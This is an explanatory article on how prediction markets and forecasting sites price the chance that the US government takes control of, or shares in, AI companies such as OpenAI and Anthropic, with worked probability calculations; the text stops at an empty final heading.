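# Prediction markets on AI policy: forecasting whether governments will take control of AI companies

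## How a prediction market works and what government control of a company can mean

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. Most trading concerns sport, elections and economic figures, but several markets now cover whether a government, usually that of the United States, will nationalise an AI company, take control of it or buy a share of it. The contract's price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Its accuracy depends on who trades and how much. It also depends on the exact wording of the event, because governments can control a company in many ways, and few people would call all of them nationalisation.

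Investors have the most obvious use for a market's probability. Between January 2025 and mid-2026, the US government announced thirty deals involving direct ownership of companies, worth $26.7 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio*. Fortune (2026) described small investors rushing to guess the next company before the announcement, since a correct guess almost guaranteed an initial jump in the share price. An AI company could use the probability to decide how much government work to take on. A legislator could use it to decide whether to draft rules for a state-run laboratory now, and safety researchers could use it to choose between work that assumes regulated private laboratories and work that assumes government control. These groups may not be looking at the prices, though. In the magazine Asterisk (2026), the creator of Google's internal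 prediction market analyzed Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges. He counted 1,710 markets on policy outcomes, with $1.42 billion of trading, most of it on a handful of famous questions such as a US government shutdown. He thought the busy markets were accurate but found no evidence that anyone was paying attention to them.

### A contract and its price

A standard Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A No contract pays $1 if the event does not happen. One of each always pays $1 in total, so the two prices should add up to about $1. Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook* explains how a new market gets its first price. If one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, the exchange turns their combined dollar into one contract of each kind.

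Suppose a Yes contract on the nationalisation of a company trades at 40 cents, and a trader thinks the chance is only 25%. She buys 100 No contracts at 60 cents each, for $60. If her estimate is right, they are worth $75 on average, so her expected gain is $15. If the government does nationalise the company, she loses her $60. Her purchase also uses up the offers to buy Yes at 40 cents, so the next trade may well be at a lower price. Traders who think the price is too low push it up. People therefore read a price of 40 cents as a 40% probability, because if the probability were different, someone who knew it could expect to make money by trading.

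The screen shows a single figure, but the market has two prices. The bid is the highest price anyone currently offers for Yes, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone will sell it. In Polymarket's example, the bid is 34 cents and the ask is 40 cents. The site displays the midpoint, 37%, although a buyer pays 40 cents and a seller receives 34. When the gap exceeds 10 cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old in a quiet market.

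Fees also reduce a trader's profit. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports that until April 2025 Kalshi charged anyone who accepted a standing offer 7 cents × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars. The fee is about 1.7 cents on a 60-cent contract, so the trader above would expect a profit only if she put the chance of nationalisation below about 38%.

Even without fees, the price may differ from traders' average belief. In a 2006 model by the economist Charles Manski, cited by Bürgi and colleagues, each trader stakes all their wealth on whichever contract looks like the better buy. At a price of 40 cents, Yes buyers put up 40 cents of every dollar and No buyers put up 60. So 40% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 40%, and 60% to people who think it is below, but their beliefs can be any distance from 40%. If the first group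 thinks the chance is barely over 40% and the second thinks it is zero, the average belief, weighted by money, is about 16%. If the first group is certain of Yes and the second thinks the chance is just under 40%, the average is about 64%. In general, a price of p is consistent with any average between p² and 2p − p². Later economists showed that the price equals the average belief if beliefs are spread symmetrically and traders bet more cautiously, according to logarithmic utility. Real traders may not meet these narrow conditions.

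Bürgi and colleagues examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025 and found that events happened roughly as often as their prices implied, except when prices were low. People who bought contracts at under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. Economists call this pattern favourite–longshot bias. A loss of that size would mean that events priced at 5 cents happen about 2% of the time, so a low price on a government takeover may overstate its probability.

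Those figures come from the last ten days before each market closed, but a contract on nationalisation may run for years. Prices for unlikely, distant events can stay too high even when most traders know it, because correcting them ties up money for a long time. Someone who is sure that an event priced at 5 cents will never happen must tie up 95 cents until the closing date to earn 5, and a savings account may pay more. Thin trading is also a problem. Asterisk found that among markets lasting 90 days or more, those with more trading were more accurate.

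### Exchanges, play money and polls

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges. Kalshi is registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)* (North, Morris and colleagues, 2026) explains that US law calls the exchanges' products event contracts and usually treats them as swaps, a broad class of financial agreement. The exchange itself certifies that a new contract is lawful and may then list it, unless the CFTC opens a 90-day review. The CFTC can bar contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or similar activities if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Government takeovers of companies are not on that list. The CFTC approved a final rule amending its regulation on these activities on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's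 *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026).

Traders on Manifold bet with mana, a play-money currency that Manifold says users cannot convert to cash. Anyone can write a question, so the site hosts narrow and elaborate questions that no commercial exchange would list. An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, lets people trade even when no other traders are active.

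Metaculus is a forecasting poll. Its users buy nothing and stake no money, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses. They state probabilities, and the site publishes the median, giving recent forecasts more weight, and scores each person once the answer is known. A Metaculus figure therefore has no bid and ask, and nobody has to lock up money for years to correct it. However, one well-informed forecaster barely moves the median, whereas a trader with strong evidence can move a market price by betting a large sum.

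### Who decides what happened

Resolution is the decision about whether the event happened, and it determines the payout. The resolution criteria are the written rules and named sources for that decision. Traders know their payout depends on this decision, so the price reflects the chance that whoever resolves the question will say Yes, which can differ from the chance that a reasonable person would.

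Kalshi resolves its own contracts. Its staff follow the rules and use the source named in each contract's terms, usually within hours of receiving the data, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*.

On Polymarket, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone else then has two hours to dispute it by posting the same amount. A first dispute leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, who debate for a day or two and then vote. A contested outcome therefore takes four to six days to settle. Polymarket may add a clarification after trading has begun, but says this cannot change the question's fundamental intent. It also warns traders to rely on a market's rules rather than its title, which only describes the question.

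On Manifold, the person who wrote the question resolves it and may use personal judgement. Manifold says its moderators overturn the result only in exceptional cases. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions. Instead of Yes or No, they can declare a question Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, or Annulled when one of its assumptions has failed. Metaculus scores no one in either case.

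### From contract work to ownership

None of these procedures helps much if the question contains a word like "control" and leaves it undefined. Governments have at least eight ways of gaining influence over a company, here in rough order of strength:

1. **Contract work.** The government is a customer. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to buy all the magnets of the rare-earth company MP Materials for ten years, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests* reports.
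2. **Licensing.** The company needs official permission for some activity, and officials can refuse it or attach conditions.
3. **Compulsory orders.** Officials can require a particular act, such as filling a government order first, while managers run everything else.
4. **A minority stake.** The government owns some of the shares, as it does in the chipmaker Intel.
5. **A special share with a veto.** In June 2025 the US government received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, with power to block major business decisions, according to the same Council on Foreign Relations analysis.
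6. **Appointed directors.** The government chooses some or most of the board.
7. **Operational control.** The government directs what the company does, whoever owns it. A British law of April 2025 let ministers direct the board and workforce of British Steel, as a minister told Parliament in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *British Steel* (2025).
8. **Majority ownership.** The government holds more than half the shares or votes.

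Hard nationalisation means that a government owns most of a company, or has comprehensive control of it without majority ownership. Soft nationalisation means that a government gradually gains control through licences, vetoes, board seats or orders, while private investors still hold most of the shares. The order of the list is only approximate, because a government that buys everything a company makes may have more say in its plans than one that passively holds a tenth of its shares.

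No single legal test determines when a company becomes "nationalised". Official bodies have written definitions for their own purposes, and the definitions disagree. The strictest is from the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which sets disclosure standards for oil, gas and mining. Open Ownership's *Defining and capturing data on the ownership and control of state-owned enterprises* reports that the EITI requires the state to own half the shares plus one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also includes companies that the state controls to an equivalent degree by other means. European statisticians ask who determines a company's general policy, and the European Commission's *The Government Accounts* lists the evidence they should weigh.

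| What the government has | EITI, from Open Ownership | OECD | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the voting shares | Yes | Yes | Normally yes |
| The right to appoint most directors, without shares | No | Can be enough | Yes |
| A golden share | No | Depends on the powers it carries | Only if the powers shape current policy |
| A contract for everything the company sells | No | In exceptional cases | Can be enough |
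| Regulatory powers | No | Normally no | Only if they dictate general policy |

The OECD normally excludes firms that a government controls temporarily because of bankruptcy or conservatorship, an exception that could matter for a failing AI company.

British Steel shows that a contract's payout can depend on which test of nationalisation it uses. The Office for National Statistics, Britain's statistical agency, counted the company as part of the public sector from 12 April 2025, the day the emergency law took effect, although the Chinese firm Jingye still owned it. The government took ownership only on 16 July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Britain nationalises British Steel in bid to safeguard domestic steelmaking* (2026). A contract on nationalisation by the end of 2025 would have paid $1 under the agency's test and nothing under a test of ownership. A contract that expired in May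 2025 would have caused a different dispute, because the agency announced its decision on 20 June and backdated it to April.

A question about AI companies therefore needs a test chosen in advance and a named source that can be used to apply it. Sources can disagree even about the percentage of shares a government holds. The United States publishes no single list of its holdings, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026), which puts the government's stake in Intel at 9.9%. The Council on Foreign Relations puts it at 10%. A contract on a stake of "at least 10%" would pay out only if it used the Council's figure.

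## One sentence on control: the Kalshi and Metaculus questions

Kalshi's contract on whether the US government will take control of an AI company has a one-sentence rule. A Yes contract pays $1 if the government "has taken operational control of any private AI company or project" before 1 January 2030, as quoted by PredictMarketCap (2026), a site that collects prices. The price was 37 cents on 18 March 2026. By 7 June it was 40 cents, according to Octagon AI (2026), which analyses Kalshi's markets. Between those dates, the price fell from 43 cents to 34 on 16 April and returned to 43 on 18 April. Octagon AI found no explanation for either move.

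Traders had exchanged only 419 contracts by June, so at most $419 was at stake. The policy markets that Asterisk counted averaged about $830,000 in trading each, although a few famous questions accounted for most of the total.

In a market this small, the price can jump by nine cents without anyone changing their mind. Suppose the highest bid for Yes in April was 34 cents and the lowest offer was 43. If one person sold a contract at 34 cents and another bought one at 43 two days later, the chart would show this fall and recovery. The gap was narrower in June, when Yes cost 40 cents and No cost 62. Buying No at 62 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 38, so the highest bid for Yes was 38 cents and the lowest offer was 40.

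### What the sentence leaves open

Some outcomes would be easy to judge. If Congress passed a law like the one for British Steel, and officials used it to direct the board and workforce of OpenAI, few people would dispute a Yes. A passive 10% shareholding, like the one in Intel, would give the government no operational control. But the sentence defines none of its terms, and many plausible events lie between these two:

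- "Any" sets no minimum size. If the government took over a bankrupt start-up with ten employees, that would fit the words as well as a takeover of a leading laboratory. The price is therefore not the probability that the government takes over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which must be lower.
- "Private" could mean that private investors own the company, or that its shares do not trade on a stock exchange. In the second sense, Google and Microsoft would not count.
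- An "AI company" might or might not include a chipmaker or an operator of data centres.
- A "project" could be one model, one data centre or one research programme. If military officers ran a classified programme inside a laboratory and managers ran everything else, the government would control a project without controlling the company. On the other hand, any customer who pays for custom work directs it to some extent, and ordinary procurement is not a takeover.
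- "Operational control" could be partial or brief. An order to serve the government first settles one decision for the managers, and an order to withhold a model settles a bigger one. The sentence does not specify how many decisions officials must make, or for how long. It also does not specify whether they must use a power or merely hold it.
- "Taken" suggests force but does not require it. A company might invite officials to run its security, or accept a government manager in return for a rescue. The OECD normally excludes temporary control of a bankrupt firm from its definition of state ownership, but Kalshi's sentence has no such exception.

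Secrecy is a separate problem, because Kalshi's staff can act only on what they can confirm. The contract expires on 8 January 2030, a week after trading closes. If journalists found out in 2031 that officials had been running an AI laboratory since 2029, Kalshi would already have paid the holders of No contracts. Officials who knew earlier could not lawfully correct the price by trading, because Kalshi bans anyone with material non-public information from trading this contract.

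Traders therefore have to predict how Kalshi will read the sentence as well as what the government will do. Suppose a trader sees a 15% chance of a clear takeover, a 35% chance of a borderline event and a 50% chance of neither. The Yes contract is worth 15 cents to her if she expects Kalshi to reject every borderline case, about 40 cents if she expects it to accept 70% of them, and 50 cents if she expects it to accept them all. Another trader with the same forecast of the government's actions could refuse to pay more than 20 cents because he expects Kalshi to accept few borderline cases.

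### A lower number on Metaculus

Metaculus has a similar question, *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), with a deadline one year earlier. It opened on 11 June 2025 and covers events before 2029. The median forecast was 20% in November 2025, from 82 people, and 23% by early June 2026, from 111 people. The June figure was 17 points below Kalshi's price in the same week.

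The rise from 20% to 23% is larger than it looks, because seven months had passed without a takeover. If forecasters had kept the same estimate of the annual risk, their figure would have fallen to about 17%. In effect, they raised their estimate of the annual risk from about 7% to about 10%.

Part of the gap with Kalshi comes from the extra year. A 23% chance over the 31 months to the end of 2028 is just under 10% a year. If that rate continued through 2029, the chance of a takeover before 2030 would be about 30% (1 − 0.77 × 0.90). The later deadline therefore explains about 7 of the 17 points. To explain all of them, the chance of a takeover during 2029, given none before, would have to be 22%, more than double the rate in earlier years. A higher rate is plausible, since a new president takes office in January 2029 and AI systems will probably be more capable by then, but doubling it is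 a strong assumption.

The wording of the two titles does not obviously explain the remaining difference between the forecasts. Metaculus limits its question to US companies, whereas Kalshi's would also cover, for example, the American branch of a Chinese firm, which makes Kalshi's event slightly more likely. But Kalshi also requires the control to be "operational" and the company to be "private", both of which make its event less likely.

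The treatment of unclear cases could matter more. Metaculus can declare a question Ambiguous and score nobody, while Kalshi would ordinarily pay one side or the other on a borderline event. The trader above gave 15% to a clear takeover and 50% to no takeover, which leaves 35% for borderline cases. If she expected Metaculus to throw out all of those cases, she would consider only the other 65% and forecast 15/65, or 23%. She could then enter 23% on Metaculus and pay 40 cents on Kalshi without contradicting herself. This is an extreme case, because Metaculus would probably rule on many borderline events, but it shows that the two numbers need not reflect different views of the government.

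A third question, Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), opened on the same day and concerns a veto over the deployment of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, before 2028. The median forecast in June 2025 was 10%, compared with 20% for control before 2029, even though a veto is a weaker power than control. The earlier deadline explains some of the gap, since at a constant yearly rate the 20% would fall to about 14% for control before 2028. The word "formal" may explain some more, because an informal understanding between officials and a laboratory would not count. A veto over frontier AI would also have to cover the leading developers, while control of "any" company could involve a single small one. However, only 18 people had made forecasts, and their answers varied enough that the remaining four-point difference means little.

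Neither control figure is clearly better. Metaculus has more than a hundred forecasters, but some may not have revisited their forecasts for months. They can change their predictions only until 31 December 2027, so the forecast shown throughout 2028 won't reflect that year's news.

### Whether the price is worth correcting

Someone who accepts the Metaculus forecast, extended by a year, puts the chance of Yes on Kalshi at about 30%. In June 2026 a No contract cost 62 cents and was worth 70 cents to her on average, an expected gain of 0.70/0.62 − 1, or 13%. But she might have to wait about 3.6 years for the payout, which makes the return roughly 3.5% a year, with a 30% chance of losing her whole stake. A savings account paying 3.5% would earn her the same 8 cents or so over that period at no risk, so she has no reason to buy No and correct the price.

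Kalshi changes this calculation by paying interest on open positions as well as on cash. The rate is now 3.5%, down from 4.05% when the scheme began, and interest accrues daily on the position's value at the last traded price. At the current rate, if the price stays at its June level, the No buyer collects about 8 cents of interest on top of her expected 8-cent profit, which raises her expected return to about 6.7% a year. Idle cash on Kalshi earns the same 3.5%, so the interest removes the cost of tying up her money but doesn't reward her for trading.

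The effect on the price is large, though. Without interest, buying No beats a savings account only if the buyer puts the chance of Yes below 30%. A Yes buyer also has to wait, so she has to put it above 45%. Anyone in between would do better with the savings account. The table shows this range at the June prices for a trader who holds the contract until 2030 and could earn 3.5% elsewhere. The right-hand column adds the fee Kalshi charged until April 2025, about 1.7 cents on either contract.

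| | Before fees | After fees |
|---|---|---|
| Positions earn no interest | 30% to 45% | 28% to 47% |
| Positions earn 3.5% | 38% to 40% | 36% to 42% |

So without interest, an observer could infer little more from a price of 40 cents than that no active trader puts the probability far below 30% or far above 45%. Interest makes the price much more informative, at least in theory.

The scheme covers only users in the United States and its territories, the rate can change at any time, and a customer needs an average balance of at least $250. A trader with no other money on Kalshi would have to buy about 400 No contracts at 62 cents to reach that balance, nearly as many as the market had traded in its whole history. Buying that many would push up the price unless many offers were already waiting. Even if she could buy them all at 62 cents, her expected profit would be about $32 before fees,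 or $9 a year, and she would have to read the rules and follow the news to earn it. Interest compensates traders for waiting, but the market is still too small for the profit to justify much research.

She might not have to wait until 2030. If other traders came to agree with her within a year and the price of Yes fell to 30 cents, she could sell her No contracts for about 70 cents and make the whole 13% by then. Investors usually profit from mispriced assets this way, but it depends on other traders correcting the price soon after she buys, and their potential returns are just as poor.

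A long wait for resolution distorts low prices more. At 3.5% a year, 88 cents in the bank would grow to about $1 in 3.6 years, which matches the payout from buying No at 88 cents and winning. Yes could therefore stay at 12 cents even if every trader knew the event was impossible. The wait pushes up a price of 5 or 10 cents, but it mostly makes a price of 40 cents less precise, because both sides have substantial sums tied up.

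Lionel Page and Robert Clemen tested this idea in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013). Prices are well calibrated if, say, events that trade at 40 cents happen 40% of the time. Their model predicts that prices will be too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, and that both errors will be larger the longer a market has left to run. In a large set of transactions, they found that prices were reasonably well calibrated when little time remained and significantly biased when the end was far off. A trader could make unusual profits from the bias only if she didn't much mind having her money tied up. These results suggest that the control contract may be somewhat overpriced at 40 cents, though less so than a contract at 10 cents would be. Interest on positions should also have weakened the effect.

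### Thin trading and manipulation

No one can check the control contract's calibration directly, because it will have only one outcome. A government takeover of a company in 2028 would be consistent with a true probability of 30%, 40% or 90%. A researcher would need about 180 independent, resolved contracts priced at 40 cents to have a good chance of telling whether such contracts pay out 40% of the time or only 30%. Evidence about accuracy therefore has to come from other markets.

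The closest evidence, the study of Kalshi by Bürgi and colleagues, is encouraging about the price level because the control contract has stayed between 34 and 43 cents, well above the range where buyers lost heavily. The study is less useful for judging such a long-range forecast, because much of the relevant news is already out in a market's last ten days, and the control contract had more than 1,300 days left in June 2026. Asterisk linked more trading to greater accuracy in longer markets, which is discouraging because the control contract has had almost no trading.

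Thinly traded markets are also easier to manipulate. For *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi ran a field experiment on Manifold. They placed bets in 817 markets to shift the price in a randomly chosen direction, then recorded prices every hour. Because the bets were random, they contained no information, and a perfectly efficient market would have erased their effect. The effect faded over time but was still visible 60 days later. Prices were harder to manipulate in markets with more traders, more trading, or an outside source of probabilities for comparison.

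The control contract has an outside source in Metaculus, but it has had little trading. Someone who wanted to publicise a high probability of nationalisation could have spent about $170 at June's price to buy as many Yes contracts as the market had ever traded, if enough people were selling. The contracts might even have paid out. Sites that collect forecasts would then have copied the new price, and most readers would never have seen how little money was behind it.

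The experiment may not carry over directly to Kalshi. Manifold's traders win only play money by correcting a price, and its automated market maker will take the other side of any bet. On Kalshi a manipulator needs other people to sell to her, and on average she loses money to them on every contract she buys above its true value. The number of contracts traded also doesn't show how many offers are waiting at nearby prices. A professional firm could be offering thousands of Yes contracts at 45 cents, in which case $170 would move the price very little. The quick recovery in April is consistent with someone seeing a cheap contract and buying it, but two isolated trades would look the same.

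The best reason to take the price seriously is that large errors are much more profitable to correct than small ones. A trader who put the chance of a takeover at 5% in June could expect to make 53% on a No contract by 2030, or nearly 13% a year, before any interest. That compares well with most investments, and a few such traders with a few hundred dollars each would be enough to bring the price down. A trader who put the chance at 30% would earn about a quarter as much per year, and would have to be confident that 30% was more accurate than the market's 40%. The price is therefore decent evidence that government control of some AI company before 2030 is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain, but poor evidence that the probability is 40% rather than 30%. A change of a few cents from one week to the next is very weak evidence unless trading has also picked up.

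## Markets on government shareholdings in OpenAI and Anthropic

Contracts on government shareholdings are easier to settle than contracts on government control. To settle a contract on whether the US government will own at least 1% of OpenAI, an exchange needs only a percentage from an announcement or a filing, and does not have to judge who runs the company. Traders could bet on several such contracts in 2026, as the idea of a public stake in AI companies moved from private lobbying to the president's remarks to the press.

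### From Intel to OpenAI

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), by June 2026 it owned shares of chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies, often acquired in exchange for federal money that originally had no ownership conditions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put the total at roughly 20 private companies, including golden shares and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price), according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026).

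OpenAI first proposed a government stake to the White House more than a year before the public debate of June 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a proposal for a public wealth fund that would give citizens a stake in economic growth from AI. Kalshi's contract on a US stake in OpenAI stood at 15% that month. Bloomberg did not report OpenAI's offer to the White House until June, so traders in April may not have known about it.

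On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and give ordinary Americans votes, seats on company boards and dividends. At its latest valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI would owe shares worth $426 billion. David Sacks, until recently President Trump's adviser on AI, called the plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He argued that nationalising AI would speed up a fusion of corporations and government that had already begun.

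Trump took a different view a few hours later, telling reporters on 5 June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and that a partnership with the public "would be a beautiful thing". Polymarket's OpenAI and Anthropic contracts rose from 23% to about 40% around that day. The odds rose from 23:77 to 40:60, a factor of about 2.2. A trader who agreed with both prices must have thought Trump was about 2.2 times as likely to make such remarks if the government was going to take a stake as if it was not.

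That seems reasonable for OpenAI, because the president was endorsing something the company had asked for, but it is harder to justify for Anthropic. Four people told the Washington Examiner (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*) that Trump's claim to be discussing a partnership with the major AI companies had surprised some of those companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) described Anthropic as not taking up the idea of donating shares. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that there was also no legal mechanism for giving the public a stake.

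The proposal became more specific on 2 July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5% of the company, worth about $43 billion. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) said Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5% to US sovereign funds too. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early and linked them to rising political pressure on the company. Four days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had held no such talks.

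Three related events took place in the autumn, but none gave the government shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. At the end of September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). A week later Musk's rocket company SpaceX promised one of its shares to every active Trump Account, a government-created investment account for children, and Musk said he would match the gift (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*).

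### Kalshi's terms for a stake

Kalshi uses template terms for many of its contracts. Its template for shareholdings, *COMPANYSTAKE*, has blanks for the buyer, the company, the size of the stake and the deadline. It is far longer than the single sentence on operational control, and most of its clauses make a contract more likely to resolve Yes than the word "stake" would suggest.

The contract pays if the buyer has taken a stake of the required size or "announced it is taking a stake". A purchase also counts once someone has announced it or filed it with regulators, provided that it would establish ownership "if completed". Traders are therefore betting on whether the government decides to buy shares, which may change hands much later or never.

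Ordinary shares, voting shares and shares held by an investment vehicle under the government's full control all count toward the stake. Warrants, options and convertible debt count only if public reports of the deal treat them as equivalent to equity. In the Intel deal, for example, the government received shares and a warrant for another 5%, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business. A reporter could reasonably describe the government's stake as 10% or 15%, and the outcome of a contract with a threshold between those figures would depend on which one was reported.

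Loans, bonds and swaps do not count. If the government lent OpenAI $50 billion to build data centres, the contract would pay nothing, even if the loan came with strict conditions. A loan convertible into shares might count, depending on how the parties and the press described it.

The size of a stake normally means a percentage of all the company's equity, added up across different classes of share. Earlier holdings count towards the total. In Kalshi's example, a 9.9% stake does not meet a threshold of "at least 10%". The conflicting figures for Intel from Fortune and the Council on Foreign Relations would not matter here, because neither organisation is on Kalshi's list of sources. A government's stake can also reach a threshold because the company buys back its own shares. If the government owns 9.9 of every 100 shares and the company buys back and cancels one of the others, the government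 then owns 9.9 of 99, or exactly 10%.

The contract resolves Yes if the government crosses the threshold at any time before the deadline, even if it sells its entire stake the next day or its percentage later falls because the company issues new shares. The OECD's and European Commission's definitions of public ownership instead describe a continuing state, so a company can leave the category.

Kalshi settles these markets using a ranked list of sources. Official announcements and filings by the buyer or the company come first, including social media posts, followed by 18 news organisations in a fixed order, from The New York Times to NBC. If the Treasury announced a 5% stake and Reuters reported 4%, Kalshi would use the Treasury's figure. The ranking is less helpful when the government and the company contradict each other, because they share first place. If Trump posted that the United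 States was taking 5% of Anthropic and Anthropic denied it, Kalshi would have to choose which statement to accept.

The terms are also unclear about leaks. They exclude rumours and unconfirmed reports unless a listed source has validated them, but the listed sources include the Financial Times and The Information, which both publish stories from anonymous officials. Such a story could count as either a leak or the validation of one. The July story about OpenAI did not raise this problem because it described an offer, but a story that officials had accepted the offer would raise it.

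Finally, a Yes outcome ends the contract early, so Yes holders may get their dollar within weeks, while No holders must wait for the deadline. This makes Yes slightly more attractive than No at the same odds and may raise the price of Yes a little on contracts with distant deadlines.

### A gift, a fund and a broken deal

OpenAI's proposal is a donation, which the terms cover because they apply when a government "acquires or otherwise obtains" a stake, whatever the price. The offer alone is not enough, because the government has to take the shares or announce that it is taking them. Trump's remarks of 5 June do not count either, because they were about what the government might do.

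A public wealth fund is harder to classify because its shares may not belong to the government. If the fund belongs to the federal government and officials have said so, its shares count as the government's. If Congress instead created an independent trust to hold shares for citizens, Kalshi would have to decide whether the government fully controlled it. Sanders's fund, with voting rights for ordinary Americans, might be disputed for this reason, although a federal law would establish it and its 50% stake would far exceed the 1% threshold. The timing could also be disputed. Sanders's announcement of a bill is not a government decision, but if a president signed the bill, that might count as announcing a stake, even before any company handed over shares.

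SpaceX's gift does not count as a government stake under Kalshi's rules. The shares go into accounts that belong to children, and Kalshi excludes stakes that private owners acquire without a direct link to the government. If OpenAI and Anthropic copied SpaceX and gave 5% of their shares to Trump Accounts, a contract on a government stake should pay nothing, even though politicians might well call the gifts public ownership of AI.

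The gift also shows how long an announced transfer can take. *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026) reports that SpaceX will issue new shares for its half, diluting existing investors, and that Musk cannot give his half until a restriction on selling his shares ends in June 2027. If the recipient had been the US Treasury, a contract with a deadline at the end of 2026 could have paid out on both halves before Musk delivered his.

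If the Commerce Department announced that it was taking 5% of OpenAI and a court blocked the deal six months later, the contract would still pay Yes, probably within days of the announcement. A trader who sees a 40% chance of an announcement and a 75% chance that an announced deal will close should pay up to 40 cents for Yes. By those estimates, the probability of government ownership is only 30%, so a reader who took the price as that probability would overestimate it by ten points.

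It is less clear whether a letter of intent would count. According to Octagon AI, the government signed such letters with nine quantum computing companies in a $2 billion programme for non-controlling stakes. A letter of intent usually records a plan that either side can still abandon. The contract's wording seems to cover a letter that officials announce with the words "we are taking a stake", but probably not one where they say they intend to negotiate a stake. Kalshi can review any outcome at its own discretion before it pays, so traders would have to guess how its staff would interpret the announcement.

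### Three deadlines for the same event

In August 2026 traders could also bet on whether the US government would take at least 1% of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The COMPANYSTAKE template very probably governs this contract, because the percentage threshold and "before" deadlines match the template, which also allows Kalshi to join several companies with "and". Polymarket writes its own rules, so a market with a similar title there could resolve on different criteria.

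The contract had three deadlines for a government stake in both companies. Yes cost 16 cents for a stake before 2027, 34 cents for a stake before 2028, and 49 cents for a stake before 20 January 2029, the day Trump's term ends. Yes must cost at least as much for a later deadline as for an earlier one, since the later deadline covers every case the earlier one does. The differences between the prices show when traders expected the event.

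A trader could have bet on 2027 alone by buying Yes for the 2028 deadline at 34 cents and No for the 2027 deadline at 84 cents, for a total of $1.18. She would receive $1 from the Yes contract if the government completed the pair of stakes in 2026, $1 from the No contract if it did so after 2027 or never, and $2 from both contracts if it did so during 2027. Because she was certain to get back at least $1, she would in effect have paid 18 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens in 2027, which implies a probability of 18%.

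That is the chance as seen from August 2026. If the event has not happened by the end of 2026, the chance that it happens in 2027 is higher, at 21%. Out of 100 possible futures, the event happens by the end of 2026 in 16, and it happens in 2027 in 18 of the remaining 84. At the start of 2028, 66 futures remain, and the event happens before the final deadline in 15 of them, or 23%. The last column of the table converts each conditional chance to a yearly rate because the periods differ in length.

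| Period | Price for the deadline | Chance in this period | Chance, if not before | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 2026 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 34% to 41% |
| 2027 | 34% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| 1 January 2028 to 19 January 2029 | 49% | 15% | 23% | 22% |

The first yearly rate is a range because it depends on the day in August. Even its lower end is well above the later rates, so the prices imply that the risk was highest at first and then fell to a steady level. Traders may have thought the July talks would lead to a deal quickly or not at all, or the shortest contract may have been overpriced. If the true chance before 2027 was 10% and the other prices were right, the conditional chance for 2027 would be 27% instead of 21%, and the pattern would nearly reverse. I find the second explanation more likely than someone who believed in the talks would, but the prices cannot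 show which is right.

Each conditional chance is calculated from the difference between two prices, so small errors in the prices can change it a lot. If the first two prices were each wrong by 2 cents in opposite directions, the figure for 2027 could be anywhere from 17% to 26%. The two-point difference between the figures for 2027 and the final period is therefore too small to be meaningful.

The series also implies how prices should move if there is no news. If 2026 ends without a Yes, the first contract expires worthless. If traders' views of later years haven't changed, the price should then be 21 cents for the 2028 deadline (18 out of 84) and 39 cents for January 2029 (33 out of 84). The fall from 34 to 21 would be due only to the passage of time, though on a chart it would look like a collapse of confidence.

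### The effect of "both"

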